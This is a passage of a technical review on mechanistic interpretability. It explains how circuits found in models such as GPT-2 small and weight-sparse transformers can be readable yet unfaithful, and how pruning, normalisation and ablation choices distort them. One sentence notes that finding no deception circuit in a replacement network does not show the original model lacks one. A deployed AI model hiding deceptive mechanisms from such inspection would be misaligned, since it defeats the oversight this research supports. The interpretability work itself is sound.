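| Do the circuits work on each other's variant? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both do | 43 |
| Only one does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

The middle row is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, and four of them come from the name task. Even these don't establish that the algorithms differ, because two sets of heads could carry out the same steps.

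Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This grouping separated different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, it separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest pairs, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour for only four of those pairs. Circuits found from random groups showed some division of labour for two. Someone also has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common, which is part of stating the algorithm.

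### One network with thousands of explanations

So far the question has been whether different prompts need different explanations. A single network doing a single task can also have more than one. An exclusive-or network small enough to check by hand shows how. Its inputs *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, and it has two neurons:

n₁ = a + b

n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)

output = 3n₁ − 4n₂

| Inputs that are on | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
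|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To turn this into logic, a reader has to decide which activations count as "on". If n₁ is on from 1 upwards and n₂ is on only at 1.5, then n₁ computes OR, n₂ computes AND, and the output is "OR but not AND". But the reader could equally count n₁ as on only at 2, which makes it AND, and n₂ as on from 0.5, which makes it OR. The output is still "OR but not AND" with the neurons' roles reversed, and both readings are correct for every input.

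We can decide between the two readings here with an intervention that raises n₁ from 1 to 2 when one input is on. Under the first reading, n₁ is on at both values, so the output should not change. Under the second, AND switches on, so the output should fall to 0. The actual output is 6 − 2 = 4, which still counts as on, so the first reading is right.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, then tested every subgraph. They found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input. Each had an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

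They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for places in the network where each could be running. They tested these placements with interventions like the one above, and 159 passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Interventions therefore rule out many explanations but don't always leave only one.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit didn't single out an explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

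In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 small, a language model that might have been more constrained than these tiny networks. They searched repeatedly for circuits for the name task and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 929 edges and had 11 in common.

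Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that many subgraphs can do the task. Removing either circuit of the pair from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, even though more than nine tenths of the other circuit remained. If the two were independent mechanisms, the remaining one should have kept the model working.

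The low overlap also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce, since a stricter target leaves fewer ways to meet it. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6% when the search rewarded only the right choice of name, and 34% when the circuits had to match all of the model's next-token probabilities.

The smallest circuit found has three edges and is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to a single head in layer 10, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The circuit cuts off the inputs that normally determine where the head attends, so the head probably attends to every word about equally. A name that occurs twice would then have its score lowered twice as much, and the circuit would output the name that occurs less often.

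If this reading is right, the three edges carry out a simpler procedure than the one Wang and colleagues described, and the full model's behaviour on new inputs can distinguish the two. When Mary occurs three times and John twice, the rarer name is "John", but GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary". The tiny circuit would be easy to understand and right on most of the original sentences, but a poor guide to the model.

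### When the labels do the computing

The number of possible explanations grows further if a label can be any function of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, a test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers train an alignment map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They then replace one variable with its value from another input and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

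They proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it, as long as a few conditions hold. The most important are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any given answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. In effect, the map can then work out the algorithm's variables itself and look up an activation that gives the required output, so the network need not contain the algorithm.

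Experiments on the name task suggest that this is a practical problem. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own ability. This may be a reason to prefer linear maps, but some features may not be stored linearly, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the choice formally.

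The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the names hadn't appeared in training. Test inputs therefore have to be not only new but different in a way that a memorised answer can't handle, as a long list is for the bracket circuit.

### When several explanations are acceptable

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it predicts what the model does and helps people control it. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion in terms of different quantities but predict the same result for every experiment, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

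The comparison with physics works only if the explanations agree on every prediction that matters. Many explanations of a circuit agree on the prompts used to find it and disagree elsewhere. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, so all the explanations that fit them look equally good until someone intervenes on the neurons. A language task has almost unlimited new inputs, and each one can rule out some explanations.

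Controlling a behaviour takes more knowledge than predicting it. Someone who wants to stop a behaviour by removing a circuit needs to know whether anything else can produce it. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over if someone removes the main name-copying heads. Someone with an account that named only the main heads could have predicted the model's answers on ordinary sentences but failed to change them.

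For people who do want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules. The explanation would have to account for every state of the network, and anyone who left a part out would have to show that it had no causal role. For the bracket circuit, that would mean examining up to 1,500 more edges.

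## Small, readable graphs that misdescribe the model

A circuit can have few nodes, a good label on each and a procedure that fits in a sentence, and still describe something the full model doesn't do. Some of the clearest examples come from models trained to have few nonzero weights, which should be the easiest to describe correctly. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated OpenAI's work on such models and compared the circuits with the models they came from.

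### The same nodes in the circuit and in the model

Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple stories and searched for circuits that perform three tasks. The first is to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach". The second is to choose a pronoun that matches the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The third is to choose whether a short sentence ends with a question mark or a full stop.

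OpenAI's main result mostly held. In the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. In the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

The circuits also looked readable. In the two-name task, one node was positive when the first name was female and negative when it was male, and it lowered the score of "him". It took its input from a head that attended mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is. A reader could label these parts and describe the circuit as finding the gender of the first name and outputting the matching pronoun. But the labels came from activations in the pruned model, and several nodes behaved differently in the full model.

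| Part | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head, one-name task | Attends equally to all tokens | Attends strongly to the name |
| Node, two-name task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Node, two-name task | Depends on the first name's gender at the last token | Doesn't depend on the first name there |
| Node, punctuation task | Separates questions from other sentences | Doesn't separate them |

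The attention head in the first row attends uniformly in the circuit, because the circuit contains none of the nodes that determine where the head attends. It still produces the right answer because the nodes it copies from are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects the name. Someone who read only the circuit would conclude that attention plays no part in selecting the name, when it is an important part of what the full model does.

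Drori also searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" if the character was male and "when" if the character was female, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". About 30 nodes were enough to give these words a probability of roughly 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronouns. The larger number is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for something the model doesn't do.

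Earlier researchers had obtained good results on image tasks by masking parts of networks with random weights. A commenter on Drori's post objected that a long enough search will find something useful among random parts, and that this isn't evidence against a useful part found in a trained network. The result from the nonsense task is harder to dismiss, because the search ran on a trained model and found a circuit for behaviour that training hadn't produced.

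### A rule that fits only the prompts in the search

In the two-name task, every prompt that Drori used in the search had one male and one female name. On these prompts, matching the first name's gender gives the same pronoun as choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

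Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The circuit reached the target loss in 77 runs, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they followed the second rule. The full model gets 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts right, which it couldn't do with that rule. A researcher who ran the search only once could easily have ended up with a short, clear account of the model that was wrong.

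Simplifying a model without removing any nodes can cause similar errors. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match 20 types of brackets nested up to 10 deep. They simplified the vectors that determine where a head attends by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. On bracket patterns from training, four directions were enough to nearly match the full model's predictions. On new patterns, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

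Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original. The researchers also found gaps between simplified and original models trained on Java and tested on other programming languages, especially for predictions that depend on using one feature precisely.

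Replacing parts of a model with a more readable network carries the same risk. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs, on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step paths with the same output. A short path in an attribution graph is therefore more likely to be a product of the method, although the toy model doesn't show how often this happens in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers who find no circuit for deception in a replacement network have not shown that the original model lacks one.

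### How pruning can create a mechanism

A node's meaning can change because its activation depends on its inputs, and pruning removes some of them. Suppose a node adds two signals, one that is −1 on female names and one that is +1 on every name. The total is 1 for male names and 0 for female names, so the right label is "male names". If pruning removes the second signal, the total is 0 for male names and −1 for female names, and the label becomes "female names, negative". The difference between the genders is still 1, so the model can perform the task as before. This would produce the change in the second row of the table, though Drori didn't trace the cause.

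Normalisation, which divides a vector by its typical size, can also make a few nodes look sufficient. For example, a final vector might have four coordinates, with only the first raising the score of the right word. Ten nodes each add 0.1 to that coordinate, and other nodes bring each of the remaining three to 4.

| What remains | Vector | Typical size | First coordinate after division |
|---|---|---|---|
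| Everything | (1, 4, 4, 4) | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| One of the ten nodes | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 2 |
| The same node, with the original size kept | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 0.03 |

One node supplies a tenth of the signal but produces seven times the original result. If the researcher keeps the original divisor of 3.5, the circuit needs all ten nodes to reach 0.29. Drori found that the final vector was smaller in the pruned models and that keeping the original divisor made the circuits much larger at the same loss.

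After pruning, OpenAI's procedure also fits a scale and a shift to the final scores. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* says that pruned models are often badly calibrated without this step, and that it is unclear whether the step is principled. This fitting can restore confidence that the remaining nodes don't produce by themselves.

The search can also choose ablations whose errors cancel. Suppose node A adds 5 to the score of the right word, B subtracts 5 and C adds 1, for a total of 1. Ablating A changes the total to −4 and ablating B changes it to 6, but ablating both leaves it at 1. The search can therefore discard A and B, keep only C, and still match the original output exactly. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000, so the search has many such combinations to choose from.

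If errors cancel, keeping more of a graph can make it less accurate, because an extra node may restore one error without the one that offsets it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports results that fit this. When only a pruned graph remained, four models kept their original prediction between 0% and 77% of the time, and in three of them the rate didn't rise steadily as more of the graph was kept.

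### The ablation changes the size

Drori replaced removed activations with zeros instead of the averages OpenAI used, because zeros usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. The circuit for choosing a pronoun to match one name had about 100 nodes with averages and about 10 with zeros. In hindsight, Drori thinks the larger circuits may have been more faithful. The smaller ones had looked like progress because they improved the trade-off between loss and size.

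Normalisation is one possible reason for the difference. Averages keep the constant part of the activations, so the vector stays closer to its usual size and the model amplifies the remaining nodes less. But averages don't always give larger circuits. A commenter reported that averages had generally given smaller circuits than zeros in their experiments.

The result also depends on which texts supply the averages. A discussion of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* summarizes this as "The ablation determines the task." Averages over task prompts, unlike averages over all kinds of text, preserve what those prompts share.

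Replacing a pathway's output with its average can also fail to expose a wrong rule. Suppose the first name in Drori's two-name task adds 3 to the score of the pronoun that matches it, while the second name adds 0.5 to the score of the pronoun that doesn't match it. On opposite-gender prompts, both favour the right answer, which wins by 3.5. On same-gender prompts they conflict, and the right answer wins by 2.5. Zeroing the first name's pathway leaves only the weak one, which is right on every opposite-gender prompt and wrong on every same-gender prompt. Averaging gives the same result, because over equal numbers of male and female names the strong pathway favours neither pronoun. If the researcher instead inserts values from random prompts, the strong pathway adds 3 to the wrong pronoun half the time. The weak pathway can't make up for that, so the search would have to keep the strong one.

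Researchers can also choose the replacement values to suit the circuit. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constants that minimise the ablated model's loss, which gives smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. A circuit found with one kind of ablation may also fail with another. The search in *Circuit Condensation* (2026) inserted values from corrupted prompts. When averages replaced those values, two circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0, while one in another model still scored 0.92.

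### Circuits that do better than the model

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and used them as the nodes of a graph. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search that ablated as many nodes as possible left six. Four carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns. With only these six nodes, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

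The small graph is partly accurate, since its six nodes are almost exactly those with the strongest effects in a 150-node graph that the researchers found with a stricter search. But it wrongly implies that nothing else matters. The six nodes raise the score of "her" without suppressing the pathways that lead to other words.

In the stricter search, each node outside the graph can be anywhere between fully active and fully ablated, and gradient ascent searches for the most damaging combination. In the example with A and B, it would ablate A and leave B active. Under this adversarial test, the six-node graph gives "her" a probability below 0.0005. The probability was 0.969 when the outside nodes were set to random levels, so that test didn't reveal the problem.

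A weak test can also mislead someone checking a particular part of a graph. For the prompt "< u , v", Braun and colleagues removed the outputs of the first attention layer that matters. In the full model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In their graph, with all nodes outside it ablated, the probability stayed near 1, as if that layer weren't needed. Under the adversarial test, it fell to 0.021.

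*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) split the name task's prompts into those GPT-2 small gets right and those it gets wrong, then checked how often the original 26-head circuit chose the same name as the model.

| Replacement value | Faithfulness | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
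| Value from a similar prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Learned constant | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, so with averages the circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. Some disagreement is expected, because the model often errs when the two names' scores are close, and a small change can then alter which is higher. But the gap between right and wrong answers remained when the researchers compared answers with similar margins.

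Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new data, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The additions explain some individual mistakes. In one, they changed where the name-copying heads attended, and the answer changed from "Sara" to the model's actual choice, "Courtney". Explaining the mistakes therefore takes many more parts than the three-step procedure has. Matching the errors doesn't establish a mechanism, though, because just raising the score of the repeated name also reproduced many of them.

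### Remedies and their limits

Keeping the full model's divisor prevents the unwanted amplification, but it doesn't guarantee a better circuit. With this change, the circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of the two models Drori tested, but worse in the smaller one. Drori tuned the search once for each model and task and reused those settings in all 100 runs, so unlucky settings may explain part of the difference.

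In the study of pruned vision transformers, Zhang divided the circuit's vector by its size in the full model or in the circuit, whichever was larger. This clamp stops a small vector from growing but still lets a large one shrink. Without it, agreement between model and circuits (κ) fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for the model with 90% of its weights removed. Comparing the two without the clamp would therefore have put the dense model at a disadvantage.

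Zhang matched circuits to the model's decisions instead of the correct labels, which removes the reward for correcting the model's mistakes. The searches by Drori and by Braun and colleagues leave that reward in place. But aiming to match the model isn't sufficient. Edge Pruning is designed to match GPT-2 small, yet its circuits reproduced only 11% to 18% of the model's errors on the name task.

Adversarial ablation is a stronger test, but it is unclear how strong the adversary should be. Even with the 150-node graph for "her", the probability of that word fell to 0.443. Across the whole set of weight pieces, the divergence from the model's output was 0.83 after about 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. Some of this may be noise. If 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add or subtract 0.01, their effects roughly cancel, but ablating only the 500 that subtract raises the output by 5.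 One proposal is to make the search use the same combination of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit noise specific to each prompt.

OpenAI's researchers think that full confidence in their circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing, which tests the stated explanation as well as the choice of nodes. To test the claim that a node records only the gender of the first name, for example, researchers can replace its activation with one from any other prompt whose first name has the same gender. They also replace everything that should be irrelevant under the explanation with values from random prompts. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before. Drori considers this approach promising but possibly too strict, since a useful explanation that ignores minor details could fail.

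Drori also ran a simpler check, counting how many of the 20 most important nodes in the full model were in each circuit. All the circuits did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning, so they may only keep activations in their normal range. It is hard to say whether an explanation should include them.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

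- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge changes the result more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

The researchers applied these tests to two circuits built into models and four found in trained models. The built-in circuits behaved as expected. Of the other four, the induction circuit passed two tests and the circuit for Python documentation passed the minimality test. All four were still far better than random subgraphs. In two of them, the researchers could remove a fifth of the edges with little effect.

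The equivalence test would detect a circuit that regularly does better than the model, even though such a circuit might be scored highly on average. However, a circuit passes if the researchers find no difference, so a small sample makes passing easier. The test also compares performance only on the chosen prompts, so a circuit that follows the wrong pronoun rule could pass on opposite-gender prompts, however many there were.

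Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is at fault, and that the results are little evidence on whether training with few weights is a good idea. OpenAI's own circuits may be more faithful than Drori's, since OpenAI replaced the activations of pruned nodes with their averages instead of zeros, and its bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then comparing sparse and dense models again. If the circuits from both kinds of model grew tenfold, those from sparse models would still be smaller by the same ratio, but a circuit with 12 nodes would grow to 120.
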